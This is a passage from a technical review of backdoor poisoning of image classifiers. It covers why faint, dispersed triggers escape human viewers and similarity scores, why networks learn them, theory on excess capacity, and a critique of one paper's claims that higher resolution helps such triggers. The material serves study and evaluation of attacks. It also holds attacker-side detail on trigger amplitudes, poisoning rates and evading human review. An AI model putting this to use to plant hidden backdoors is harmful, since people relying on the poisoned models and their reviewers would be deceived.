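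Noise density helps explain when people fail to notice a trigger. Legge and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the squared contrast of the noise by the area of one element. A random trigger looks like noise to someone who does not know it, so the same calculation applies. At equal amplitude, a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel has 1/49 of the density at 224 by 224 that it has at 32 by 32, because each pixel covers 1/49 of the area. The rest of its energy lies at finer scales, partly beyond the peak of the sensitivity curve.

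Wang, Zhao and colleagues used blocks 14 pixels wide on traffic signs and 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 for their dispersed trigger, although a finer pattern was available.

| Picture, shown 10 degrees wide | Width of one element | Finest frequency (cycles per degree) | Relative density at coarse scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, signs vary by pixel | 0.31° | 1.6 | 1 |
| 224 × 224, signs vary by pixel | 0.045° | 11.2 | 1/49 |
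| 224 × 224, 14-pixel blocks | 0.63° | 0.8 | 4 |
| 32 × 32, 4-pixel blocks | 1.25° | 0.4 | 16 |

(The frequency is for alternating light and dark elements. The densities assume equal amplitude.)

The 14-pixel blocks lose most of the advantage of the larger picture. At coarse scales they have 196 times the density of a pixel-by-pixel pattern on the same picture, and four times the density of such a pattern on the small picture. Alternating blocks also have sharp edges, which add weaker waves at 3, 5 and 7 times the basic frequency, or 2.4, 4.0 and 5.6 cycles per degree. The last two are in or near the range people see best. The two triggers that Wang, Zhao and colleagues used differ only twofold in element width on the screen, although the pictures differ sevenfold in resolution.

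Zooming in makes a fine pattern easier to see. Doubling the width of the 224-pixel picture to 20 degrees lowers its finest pattern to 5.6 cycles per degree, close to the frequency at which people's vision is most sensitive. At sevenfold magnification, it falls to 1.6, the same as in the 32-pixel picture at its original displayed width. Higher resolution also helps hide the pattern only if people enlarge small pictures to view them. If a screen showed both pictures with pixels of the same size, the 32-pixel picture would be only 1.4 degrees wide, and its finest pattern would also have 11.2 cycles per degree.

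Zooming helps less where the picture's own texture hides the trigger, because it enlarges both. Parish and Sperling (1991) asked people to identify filtered letters in similarly filtered noise at four viewing distances, the farthest 32 times the nearest. Distance had no effect on how well they did. A reviewer who zooms in may thus expose a fine trigger in the sky but still miss it in the grass. (The letters were familiar shapes, though, and a secret trigger is not.)

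### Triggers made by removing colours

In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) designed a trigger around the limits of human vision. Their attack cuts each colour value from the usual 8 bits to 5 by default, which leaves 32 levels, and moves each value to the nearest level. The levels are about 8.2 apart on the original 0–255 scale, so no value moves by more than about 4. The trigger is the reduced colour depth, and the exact pixel changes depend on the picture.

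Simple rounding can leave visible bands in smooth areas. In a gradual sky, many neighbouring pixels round to the same level, and the boundary with the next level becomes a long edge. The attack therefore adds dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error to neighbours that have not yet been processed. This keeps the local average about right and moves most of the error to fine scales.

Dithering makes the trigger harder to see but makes the pixel changes slightly larger. With the standard dithering weights, and assuming the rounding errors are unrelated, the typical (root-mean-square) change rises from about 2.4 to 2.7 grey levels. A limit on each pixel's change would therefore favour the undithered version, even though its bands are easier to see.

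The attack still needs a change that the network can learn. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Zhai and Ma found that the attack success rate was still high when they removed only two of the 8 bits, but fell when they removed one. They suggest that removing one bit made too small a difference for the model to detect.

### What viewers noticed

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested how well people could spot several triggers, including their own, which warps the picture slightly. Forty participants first learned how the attack worked. For each trigger, they then judged whether each of 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers. The images were 25 German traffic signs and an altered copy of each. Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the test and added their colour-depth trigger.

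| Trigger | Altered images missed, Nguyen and Tran | Genuine images flagged, Nguyen and Tran | Altered images missed, Wang, Zhai and Ma | Genuine images flagged, Wang, Zhai and Ma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| Smooth stripes over the whole image | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
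| Warping | 38.6% | 17.4% | 42.0% | 21.8% |
| Reduced colour depth | – | – | 50.7% | 48.1% |

If the answers came from a single observer, the first test would give a d′ of about 3.9 for the stripes and 1.2 for the warping. In the second test, d′ for reduced colour depth is about zero, so viewers were guessing. When images were warped, viewers sometimes noticed that a circular sign was not quite round or that a straight edge curved.

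People spotted the smooth stripes most easily in both tests, even though the stripes covered the whole image without any bright patch. But the stripes were probably not very faint. Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of stripes on traffic signs in *DEFEAT*, and their figures imply a typical change of about 14 grey levels. The warping changed values by about 8, and people missed it far more often. The result fits the argument about smooth patterns, but it does not show that people would see stripes of three grey levels.

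The colour-depth result is closer in amplitude to Wang, Zhao and colleagues' dispersed trigger, which changed values by 3 or 4 grey levels on colour pictures. But dithering produces a fine pattern that varies with the picture, while the dispersed trigger adds the same coarse blocks to every picture, so viewers who miss one could still see the other. Neither viewer test included a faint random pattern like the dispersed trigger. Nguyen and Tran also do not give the display size or viewing distance, so their result cannot be converted into cycles per degree.

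In some ways, the triggers were easier to notice in the tests than they would be in ordinary use. The participants knew what to look for, and the genuine and altered versions of each sign were in the same set. Someone checking a large training collection would usually have neither advantage.

### Influence without noticing

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples that fool networks also influence people's choices. In their first experiment, 38 people saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels. The perturbations were large, up to 32 grey levels. People made more errors with these perturbations than with the same ones turned upside down, which largely removes their effect on networks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points.

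Three further experiments, with almost 400 people each, used smaller changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels and set no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same 256 by 256 picture and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even at 2 grey levels, their choices matched the networks' predictions more often than chance. In one experiment, people matched the prediction 52% of the time, against 50% for chance, while a network that was not used to make the changes matched it 85.3% of the time.

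That experiment used the same pair of pictures with two questions, such as which looked more like a sheep and which more like a chair. The answers changed with the question, so a general preference for the less distorted picture cannot explain the result. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, had earlier found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images dropped to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. The later study addresses part of this concern by comparing versions of one picture, but its effect at 2 grey levels is very small.

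None of these experiments tested whether people noticed the change. They show that a shift of two grey levels can affect human judgement on average, across many people and pictures, so a change described as "too small to see" may still convey information. A random trigger is a weaker test case because its shape is unrelated to cats or chairs.

### What similarity scores miss

Viewer tests take time, so papers on triggers often report SSIM and LPIPS instead, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did. Wang, Zhai and Ma argue that SSIM and distances such as the L2 norm do not match human vision. Zhao and colleagues compared the *DEFEAT* attack, which spreads a faint pattern computed from a network over the picture, with a small visible patch. The results show one way SSIM and such distances can mislead.

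| Images | Trigger | SSIM (higher is more similar) | LPIPS (lower is more similar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Visible patch | 0.9763 | 0.0012 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Faint, spread out | 0.9813 | 0.0009 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Visible patch | 0.9955 | 0.0062 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Faint, spread out | 0.9765 | 0.0159 |

The faint trigger scores better than the patch on both measures at the small image size, but worse on both at the large size. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the patch taking up a smaller share of a larger image. SSIM averages over many small windows, and a window the patch does not touch scores a perfect 1. If half a percent of the windows scored only 0.1 because of the patch, the average would still be 0.9955. A person, however, looks straight at the odd square and ignores the unchanged area around it. Zhao and colleagues also say the patch looks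 unnatural, but they support this with example images and maps of the network's internal responses, not a viewer test.

The ranking of smooth stripes and warping by score also changes between datasets. On traffic signs, warped images score as much closer to the original, which agrees with the viewers. On CIFAR-10, striped images score as closer, with an SSIM of 0.9578 against 0.8854 for warping. Without a viewer test on CIFAR-10, it is unclear whether people would agree.

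Another weakness of LPIPS is that it relies on the responses of a trained network. A network and a person can respond very differently to the same faint change, as the 85% and 52% agreement in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment shows.

SSIM and LPIPS don't take account of how the image is displayed. A 224 by 224 image gets the same scores whether it fills 5 or 40 degrees of the viewer's visual field. At 5 degrees, its finest pattern has 22.4 cycles per degree, well above the frequency the eye is most sensitive to, while at 40 degrees it has 2.8.

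## Why does training pick up so faint a pattern, and when does it fail to?

A trigger that is detectable in principle is still useless to an attacker unless training produces weights that respond to it. A network starts with random weights or weights from another task, and the trigger is only a faint addition to some of its training images, often a few hundred among tens of thousands. Networks have often learned such triggers anyway, but they have also failed to learn them on harder image collections.

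### A cue that never varies

Dogs differ in pose, colour and size, and photographs of them differ in lighting and background, so a network needs many examples and several layers to recognise one. A fixed trigger changes the same pixel values by the same amounts every time, and it always comes with the same label. In a poisoned picture of a dog labelled "cat", the dog is evidence against that label. The network can fit the label by memorising the picture or by using the trigger, but only the trigger works for all the poisoned pictures.

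Training changes the weights in small steps. In a linear classifier, each picture moves the weights for a class towards its own pixel values if it has that class's label, and away from them if not. The trigger moves the weights in the same direction in every poisoned picture, while the effects of the photographs differ in direction and partly cancel. The square-root rule therefore applies across pictures too.

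As a rough calculation, suppose a two-class linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step on 50,000 pictures, of which 500 carry a trigger of ±4 grey levels. If the pixels are independent, each weight receives 500 × 4 = 2,000 units from the trigger and a random remainder of about 73.6 × √50,000, or 16,500, from the photographs. The correlation between the weights and the trigger is therefore 0.12, and the classifier reaches 12% of the best possible d′, which gives a d′ of 0.36 on a 32 by 32 colour picture and 2.5 on a 224 by 224 one. With 5,000 poisoned pictures, the correlation would be 0.77.

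Halving the amplitude halves this correlation and also halves d′ for any given set of weights, so d′ after the first step falls to a quarter. Later steps improve the weights, but with a very faint trigger, training starts with little signal.

### From small filters to the whole picture

A convolutional network has to build its trigger detector from small filters that slide over the image. It often combines their responses by pooling, which replaces many neighbouring responses with their average or maximum.

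A chessboard trigger raises and lowers alternate pixels by m. A 3 by 3 filter with alternating signs responds to it with +9m in one position and −9m when shifted by one pixel. These responses would cancel if the network averaged them directly, but most networks first set negative responses to zero. On a varied photograph, the positions where the chessboard pushes the response up then gain more than the others lose, so the average rises. It rises by about 12% if the push is half the normal spread of the filter's responses, but by only 3% if the push is a quarter of that spread.

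Increasing the resolution from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 makes this average about 7 times steadier, because it pools over more positions. But the rise depends on the square of the amplitude, so the required amplitude falls only by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, compared with 7 for the weighted sum of all pixels. The actual reduction is smaller still, because some photographs contain more fine texture than others, and pooling within a picture does not average out that difference.

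Networks can detect the pattern better if they preserve information about position. A filter that moves two pixels at a time lines up with the chessboard in the same way at every step, so its responses all have the same sign. Some networks also pass a coarse map of positions to their final layers, which can weight each position separately. A random pattern is harder for small filters to detect than a chessboard because its local arrangement varies across the image.

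Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a chessboard trigger of size 2/255. Judging by the L2 norm they report, the trigger raised every other pixel by 2 grey levels and left the rest unchanged. This is equivalent to brightening the picture slightly and adding a pattern of ±1. Plain correlation would succeed only about 65% of the time on such a pattern. The trained network gave the attacker's label to 96.9% of triggered pictures and classified 91.4% of clean ones correctly.

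Their training also randomly flipped pictures left to right. Flipping a chessboard pattern that is 32 pixels wide swaps its raised and unraised pixels, so a single weighted sum would respond in opposite ways to the two versions. The network had to learn a detector that worked for both. Nonlinear filters and pooling make this possible.

Li and colleagues also compared the network's internal responses to the same pictures with and without a patch trigger. For one unit near the output, the two sets of responses were almost identical in a clean network but clearly separate in a poisoned one. They found that the trigger in a successful attack shifts the responses to different pictures in a similar direction.

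### Fine patterns and coarse ones

The chessboard is the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, which may be why so little of it was enough. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) uses spatial frequency to explain how networks learn triggers. The labels of ordinary pictures depend mainly on coarse shapes, and earlier work had found that networks fit coarse components before fine ones. In poisoned pictures, the coarse shapes no longer predict the label, but the trigger gives pictures from different classes a shared frequency pattern, which the network links to the attacker's label.

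In one test, researchers split pictures into coarse and fine components and trained networks on one or the other. Networks trained on only the fine components struggled to classify new clean pictures but quickly learned the triggers. Those trained on only the coarse components learned visible triggers, such as a patch, but had difficulty with faint ones, such as warping.

Rao and colleagues then used fixed random noise as the trigger and varied its strength. Noise in the fine components gave a high attack success rate at a strength of 0.06. Noise in the coarse components needed a strength of 0.8, about 13 times as much, and still succeeded less often. These strengths apply to each frequency component, so the L2 norms also differ by a factor of 13 only if the two bands contained the same number of components.

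The results of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. With the same number of poisoned pictures, a trigger that changed a single pixel by 75 grey levels succeeded 89.1% of the time. This was less often than the chessboard, although the single-pixel trigger's L2 norm was 1.7 times as large. The d′ formula for independent pixels, which ignores the similarity between neighbouring pixels, would rank the two triggers the other way round.

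### Room for a second rule

A network can learn the trigger without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures only if the clean pictures leave some of its behaviour undetermined. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this freedom memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary inputs. They count only sets that the attacker could produce by adding an allowed trigger.

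If the capacity is above zero, a backdoor attack exists, and a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once. The version of this result in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) also gives the converse: if the capacity is zero, no attack that meets its conditions can succeed. In an extreme case, the capacity would be zero because the clean data covered every possible input, leaving the attacker nothing to relabel.

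Their main example is a linear classifier whose clean d-dimensional inputs all lie in a subspace of s dimensions, with s smaller than d. Clean data therefore don't constrain the weights in directions perpendicular to the subspace. An attacker can choose a trigger in one of those directions, and fitting the poisoned examples sets the weight in that direction without changing the score of any clean input.

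The attacker doesn't need to know the subspace. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction is enough, with high probability, if d is at least of the order of s log(s/δ)/γ², where δ is the allowed chance of failure and γ is the margin, the distance from the clean examples to the dividing line. For example, Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 pixels. Apart from rounding, the enlarged images occupy at most 3,072 of 49,152 dimensions. A random trigger added after the enlargement has, on average, only 1/16 of its squared L2 norm inside that subspace. The other 15/16 lies in directions that the clean images don't constrain.

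Real high-resolution photographs are less favorable to the attacker because camera noise and fine texture add some variation in every direction, making the subspace only approximate. The theorem also assumes that the learner fits all its training data, and it guarantees success only with enough poisoned examples, a number that grows with the input dimension. For 3,072 input values and a 5% failure rate, that number is about 61,000 before a constant factor, which is more than the CIFAR-10 training set contains. Attacks succeed in experiments with far fewer poisoned examples, so the guarantee is very conservative.

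Manoj and Blum also give a case that favours the defender. Suppose the learner must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the line, while keeping the L2 norm of its weights at or below 1/γ. A trigger with an L2 norm of at most γ can then change a score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1. Moving a picture from −1 to +1 requires a change of 2, so the learner cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned pictures, and the defender can take this failure as a warning.

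Enlarging the pictures doesn't help the attacker get around this limit. If each pixel becomes a 7 by 7 block, the margin and all other distances between pictures grow sevenfold, but so does the L2 norm of a dispersed trigger of fixed amplitude. The limiting amplitude therefore stays the same.

### Directions in which clean pictures vary little

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, replace the strict subspace with a distribution of clean data. Their attacker can poison the data but cannot control training. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs are of the same order as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

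They find that success depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger's direction and L2 norm, and the clean data's distribution. For a given L2 norm, the best direction is the one in which clean data become rare fastest. If the data lie in a subspace, the required norm can be arbitrarily small. Their proof assumes that clean data become steadily rarer with distance from each class average, as in a normal distribution. It also assumes a constant trigger, so it doesn't cover warping or reduced colour depth.

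Even a learner with unlimited data must decide whether a picture that seems to contain the trigger is poisoned or is a clean picture that happens to resemble the pattern. Clean pictures are much more common, so the evidence for the trigger must be strong enough to make up for this. In the weighted-sum model with normally distributed noise, a 99.9% success rate requires a d′ of 6.8 if 10% of the pictures are poisoned, 7.4 if 1% are, and 7.9 if 0.1% are. Cutting the poisoning rate a hundredfold therefore raises the required amplitude by only about 16%. The rate matters more for a real network, which has limited data and needs enough poisoned pictures to learn the pattern.

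Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) include that limit in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They analyse linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, when the number of pixel values is comparable to the number of pictures. The two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The analysis requires the trigger to have almost no overlap with the difference between the class averages, which is plausible for a random pattern.

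For a classifier trained on squared error, they derive how strongly the learned weights point along the trigger:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

α is the trigger's L2 norm in the training pictures, and A, B and C do not depend on it. As α grows from zero, h rises, reaches a peak at α = √(B/C), and falls. A strong trigger makes the poisoned pictures so easy to classify that a small weight is enough. An attacker who trains with a strong trigger and later uses a fainter one can therefore do worse than one who trained with a moderate trigger. Clean accuracy, meanwhile, keeps rising with α.

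If the attacker uses the same trigger strength α in training and afterwards, the trigger's effect on the score is αh(α). This rises steadily with α and then levels off, so fainter triggers don't generally work better. For faint triggers, the effect is proportional to α², so halving the strength cuts the effect to a quarter, as in the one-step calculation.

Flynn and colleagues also prove that, for a given L2 norm, the best trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least. The classifier's sensitivity to a trigger along a principal direction of the data depends on 1/(λ + τs²), where s² is the data's variance in that direction, λ is the penalty on large weights and τ is a positive constant. Lower variance helps the attacker, but once τs² is much smaller than λ, lowering it further makes little difference. The penalty therefore rules out arbitrarily small triggers, even in a direction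 where clean images never vary.

They checked these results on the first two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, with 5% of the data poisoned. A linear classifier trained on the real pictures closely matched the predictions. ResNet-18, which their proofs do not cover, showed the same peak when they varied the strength of a 2 by 2 pixel patch. In a separate test, they spread the trigger over the principal directions of the pictures, and it worked best in the directions with the least variance. In photographs, these directions are mostly fine patterns, so the result is consistent with the frequency account and with how watermark detectors work when they filter out smooth content.

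A larger picture has more such directions, but the classifier also has more weights to estimate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the number of pixel values in each picture was about 0.32 times the number of training pictures, and estimation noise accounted for about 20% of the variance of the classifier's output. With the same number of 224 by 224 pictures, the ratio would be about 16. How much noise this would add depends on how the extra pixels vary, so the theory gives no simple rule for the effect of resolution.

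### Faint triggers that networks did not learn

Li and colleagues had trouble planting faint triggers outside CIFAR-10. They used German traffic signs, the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100, and three collections of larger pictures: TinyImageNet, with 200 classes; ImageNette, with ten easily distinguished classes; and their subset of VGGFace2, with the faces of 18 people.

| Images | Size | Chessboard trigger | Patch trigger |
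|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | +2: 96.9% | 3 × 3: 95.7% |
| German traffic signs | 32 × 32 | +6: 100% | 3 × 3: 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | +6: 91.7% | 3 × 3: 90.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | Not learned | 6 × 6: 80.6% |
| ImageNette | 256 × 256 | Not learned | 21 × 21: 91.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 224 × 224 | Not learned | 21 × 21: 97.7% |

(The number after each plus sign is the change to alternate pixels in grey levels. Percentages are attack success rates.)

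The chessboard pattern was raised from 2 grey levels on CIFAR-10 to 6 on CIFAR-100 to make the attack effective. The picture size and the number of poisoned pictures (900 on CIFAR-10 and 990 on CIFAR-100) were almost the same, so neither can explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many pictures in each. A harder classification task may make a faint extra cue harder to learn, as Li and colleagues suggest when they blame the complexity of the data.

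On the three larger collections, the networks learned only the patch trigger, which is a more serious problem for the claim that resolution helps. An ImageNette image has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by the simple weighted-sum formula a trigger should need only one eighth of the amplitude. ImageNette has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, so the number of classes cannot explain the failure there.

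Even the patch had to be larger in larger pictures, and its width was 8 to 9% of the picture's width in every collection. In the weighted-sum model with independent pixels, however, a 3 by 3 patch would be equally detectable at any picture size.

Other things changed along with the resolution. Only about 400 ImageNette pictures and 170 VGGFace2 pictures carried the trigger. The one-step calculation depends on the number of poisoned pictures divided by the square root of the total, which is about 4 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and about 2 for VGGFace2. Having fewer poisoned pictures might therefore explain the failure on VGGFace2, but probably not the one on ImageNette. The networks also differed, and the one for faces started from weights trained on another task. Li and colleagues report the failures in a single sentence, without giving the amplitudes they tried or the success rates,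 so a somewhat stronger chessboard might have worked.

### Trigger size and poisoning rate

Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks on enlarged images, varying the trigger size and poisoning rate. Their main tests used square patches, because an earlier study had found squares more effective than blended patterns. The patches were 4, 6 or 8% as wide as the image, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.5 to 2%.

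The trigger's size mattered more than the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 128 by 128, with 1% of the training set poisoned, widening a black corner patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack's success rate against ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%, although it increased the patch's L2 norm by only a third. One would expect such a sharp rise near a detection threshold, and the greater importance of size agrees with the calculation for a learner with unlimited data.

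Making a patch larger did not always make it work. On TinyImageNet pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, patches in the middle worked, but patches in the corners mostly had a success rate near zero. Even the largest green patch, about 18 pixels wide, reached at most 40% in the corners. A dispersed trigger covers both the middle and the corners, but these experiments cannot show whether that would make it easier to learn.

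The attack's success also depended on which weights training could change. Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on other photographs and kept most of their layers fixed. VGG, the network with the most units, was usually the easiest to backdoor, which they attribute to its larger capacity. The attack's success rate on AlexNet, an older network, was nearly zero when they retrained only its last layer, but AlexNet began to learn the trigger when they retrained all of its final, fully connected layers. Capacity alone does not explain the difference between the two networks, since their final layers are very similar. They suspect the cause is AlexNet's dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but they have not confirmed this.

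Layers that stay fixed during training are probably a greater obstacle to a faint, dispersed trigger than to a patch. Filters trained on ordinary photographs already detect the edges of a bright square, but they may barely respond to a ripple of one or two grey levels. An attacker who supplies only data cannot make the victim retrain those filters.

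## Did trained networks respond to a dispersed trigger, and did image size help?

An attacker who trains the network can adjust every layer, so fixed filters are no obstacle. Wang and colleagues tested their dispersed trigger in this setting, and the claim that higher resolution strengthens such triggers comes directly from their paper. Their networks learned faint triggers at both image sizes, but the evidence that higher resolution helped is much weaker.

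### The 2022 experiment

The trigger was a random pattern of +m and −m grey levels, arranged in square blocks that covered all of the image except its margins. Wang and colleagues added it to 5% of the training images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Belgian traffic signs, and a small fully connected network on MNIST digits. They repeated each experiment with five random triggers.

| Images | Amplitude | Attack success rate (range) | Mean | Loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points |
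|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 95.9–98.1% | 96.7% | 0.7–1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 95.3–97.6% | 96.4% | 0.5–2.4 |
| Belgian signs, 224 × 224 | 3 | 97.3–98.7% | 98.3% | 1.4–2.4 |

The paper defines the success rate over every test image, apparently including those already in the attacker's class. For CIFAR-10 that class was "dog", and a tenth of the test images are dogs, so a network unaffected by the trigger would still score about 10%. Leaving the dogs out would lower a success rate of 92% only to about 91%.

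Wang and colleagues also ran AdvGAN and UAT, two attacks that compute a faint perturbation for a network with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded 77% of the time with changes of up to 8 grey levels, and UAT succeeded 63% of the time with changes of up to 10, while the planted trigger reached 94% at an amplitude of 5. On the traffic signs, both attacks succeeded only 24% of the time, against 99.6% for the planted trigger. Training the network to respond to the pattern evidently made the attack much more successful.

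### Success at different amplitudes

The published minimum amplitude is about 25 times lower for the traffic signs than for CIFAR-10, but the main experiments used amplitudes of 3 for the traffic signs and 4 for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also tested other amplitudes, which allow a more direct comparison with their perceptron formula.

| Amplitude | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, formula | Signs, measured | Signs, formula |
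|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 57% | – | 88% |
| 2 | 91.3% | 63% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 69% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 74% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 79% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 96.5% | 84% | – | over 99.9% |

(The formula columns leave out the disputed repetition factor.)

The formula underestimates the attack success rate for the small images and overestimates it for the large ones. At an amplitude of 2, it predicts a rate 36 percentage points higher for the signs than for CIFAR-10. The measured rate was 0.6 points lower for the signs, a difference no larger than chance would produce with test sets of this size. Including the repetition factor raises the CIFAR-10 prediction at an amplitude of 1 to 82%, still below the measured rate, and the prediction for the signs at an amplitude of 2 to practically 100%, although more than 9% of those attacks failed.

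At amplitudes of 3 and above, the triggers succeeded more often on the signs than on CIFAR-10, by 2.6 to 6.5 points. This is the best support in the data for the claim about resolution. However, the figures appear to come from one network per amplitude, and success on CIFAR-10 already varied by 2.3 points across five triggers of equal amplitude. The CIFAR-10 run used for the comparison at amplitude 4 was the least successful of those five.

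Comparing success rates alone understates the gap between the formula and the CIFAR-10 results. The formula places the dividing line halfway, so a 57% success rate comes with false alarms on 43% of clean pictures. The real network at an amplitude of 1 classified 89.0% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 89.5% for a network without a backdoor. If false alarms caused all of that loss, the success rate implies a d′ of about 4. That is roughly six times what plain correlation with a balanced pattern would give, so the network trained on small images did far better than the simple detector. The same calculation for the signs at an amplitude of 2 gives a d′ of about 3.2, a third of what plain correlation would give, so the network trained on large images did far worse than the simple detector.

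### Why is the CIFAR-10 curve so flat?

Raising the trigger's amplitude sixfold on CIFAR-10 raised the success rate by only four points. Some levelling off is plausible, and the theory of Flynn and colleagues predicts it. But the theory also predicts that a trigger quickly loses its effect once it is faint enough, and there was no sign of that even at one grey level.

The similarity scores may point to another explanation, because some of them don't change with amplitude as expected. The squared change grows with the square of the amplitude, so doubling a faint trigger's amplitude should make SSIM's shortfall from a perfect 1 about three to four times as large. On the sign images, the shortfall rises fourfold, from 0.008 at an amplitude of 2 to 0.032 at 4. On CIFAR-10, it only doubles, from 0.016 at an amplitude of 3 to 0.032 at 6. The example pictures fit even less well, since their SSIM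 is 0.992 at amplitudes of both 1 and 3.

Perhaps the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures also differed from the originals in a way that did not depend on m, for instance because a processing step rescaled pixel values. The preprint describes one such step, which multiplies the trigger by the images' standard deviation and adds their mean, but does not specify whether the experiments used it. A network could learn this constant side effect instead of the random pattern. This is conjecture, and different example pictures or a different way of computing SSIM might also explain the numbers. Putting pictures through the same steps with an amplitude of zero would show whether the steps alone change them.

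The success at one grey level is less surprising given independent evidence from the chessboard trigger in the last section, which was about equally faint and also worked on CIFAR-10. But the chessboard was much finer than the four-pixel blocks of the 2022 trigger, which should be harder to learn.

### Similarity scores and patches

Measured by LPIPS, where a lower score means more similar images, the trigger changes the signs more than the CIFAR-10 images, even though a fainter trigger on a larger image should be harder to see. At an amplitude of 3, LPIPS is 0.0186 on the signs and 0.0022 on CIFAR-10. The signs still score worse at an amplitude of 2 (0.0085) than CIFAR-10 does at 6 (0.0044). SSIM is 0.984 for both at an amplitude of 3.

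LPIPS depends on image size in ways unrelated to visibility, so the eightfold higher score on the signs does not mean that the trigger was eight times as visible there. In the *DEFEAT* measurements, the score for a visible patch also rose about fivefold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. Nor are the scores evidence that the larger images hid the trigger better. Wang and colleagues ran no test with human viewers and based their claim of imperceptibility on SSIM, LPIPS and example pictures.

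They compared the trigger with a BadNets-style patch, which they also made partly transparent. On CIFAR-10 the results were as follows.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy, in points | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 99.9% | 6.7 | 0.896 | 0.0716 |
| Patch, 70% transparent | 98.0% | 7.1 | 0.971 | 0.0059 |
| Patch, 90% transparent | 95.7% | 2.9 | 0.992 | 0.0008 |
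| Dispersed, amplitude 4 | 95.3% | 2.4 | 0.979 | 0.0031 |
| Dispersed, amplitude 6 | 96.5% | 1.4 | 0.968 | 0.0044 |

The dispersed trigger scores much better on similarity than the opaque patch, but a patch at 90% transparency succeeds about as often as the dispersed trigger at amplitude 4 and scores better on both measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transparent patches can do slightly better on CIFAR-10. They stress that their trigger generally reduces clean accuracy less, although the difference from the faintest patch is only half a point.

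They claim a clearer advantage on the traffic signs. For one example sign, the dispersed trigger at an amplitude of 3 has an LPIPS of 0.009, compared with 0.046 for a patch at 70% transparency and 0.137 for an opaque one. The dispersed trigger and the 70% patch have nearly the same SSIM (0.987 and 0.988). The comparison does not include a patch at 90% transparency, the version that did best on CIFAR-10.

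*DEFEAT* reported the reverse order, with the patch scoring better on the large images. The two papers used different patches and triggers, so the ranking probably depends more on those choices than on resolution.

Another comparison, with an attack called RobNet that places patches in several locations, is less informative. On the signs, RobNet succeeded at most 16% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by about 46 points. With a drop that large, the backdoored network probably did not train properly.

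Some of the preprint's similarity scores are also wrong. All ten pairs of scores in its MNIST table repeat entries from the table for a single Belgian sign, including entries that belong to other attacks. The repeated SSIM scores range from 0.947 to 0.993, but a later table gives MNIST an SSIM of 0.864 at the same amplitude. That later table also lists CIFAR-10's scores at an amplitude of 4 as the signs' scores at an amplitude of 5. With the signs' own SSIM of 0.959, the dispersed trigger would rank below AdvGAN (0.967), not above it. These scores are worth checking against the journal version before use, which Wang and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*.

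### What else differed between the datasets

Even a large difference in success between CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs would not show what resolution does, because so much else changed.

| | CIFAR-10 | Belgian signs |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Classes | 10 | 62 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 4,570 |
| Poisoned images | 2,500 | 228 |
| Width of one block | 4 pixels | 14 pixels |
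| Random signs in the pattern, roughly | 73 | 318 |
| Share of values changed | 77% | 83% |

(The share for CIFAR-10 assumes 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 changed values. The paper gives 2,325, apparently with two digits swapped.)

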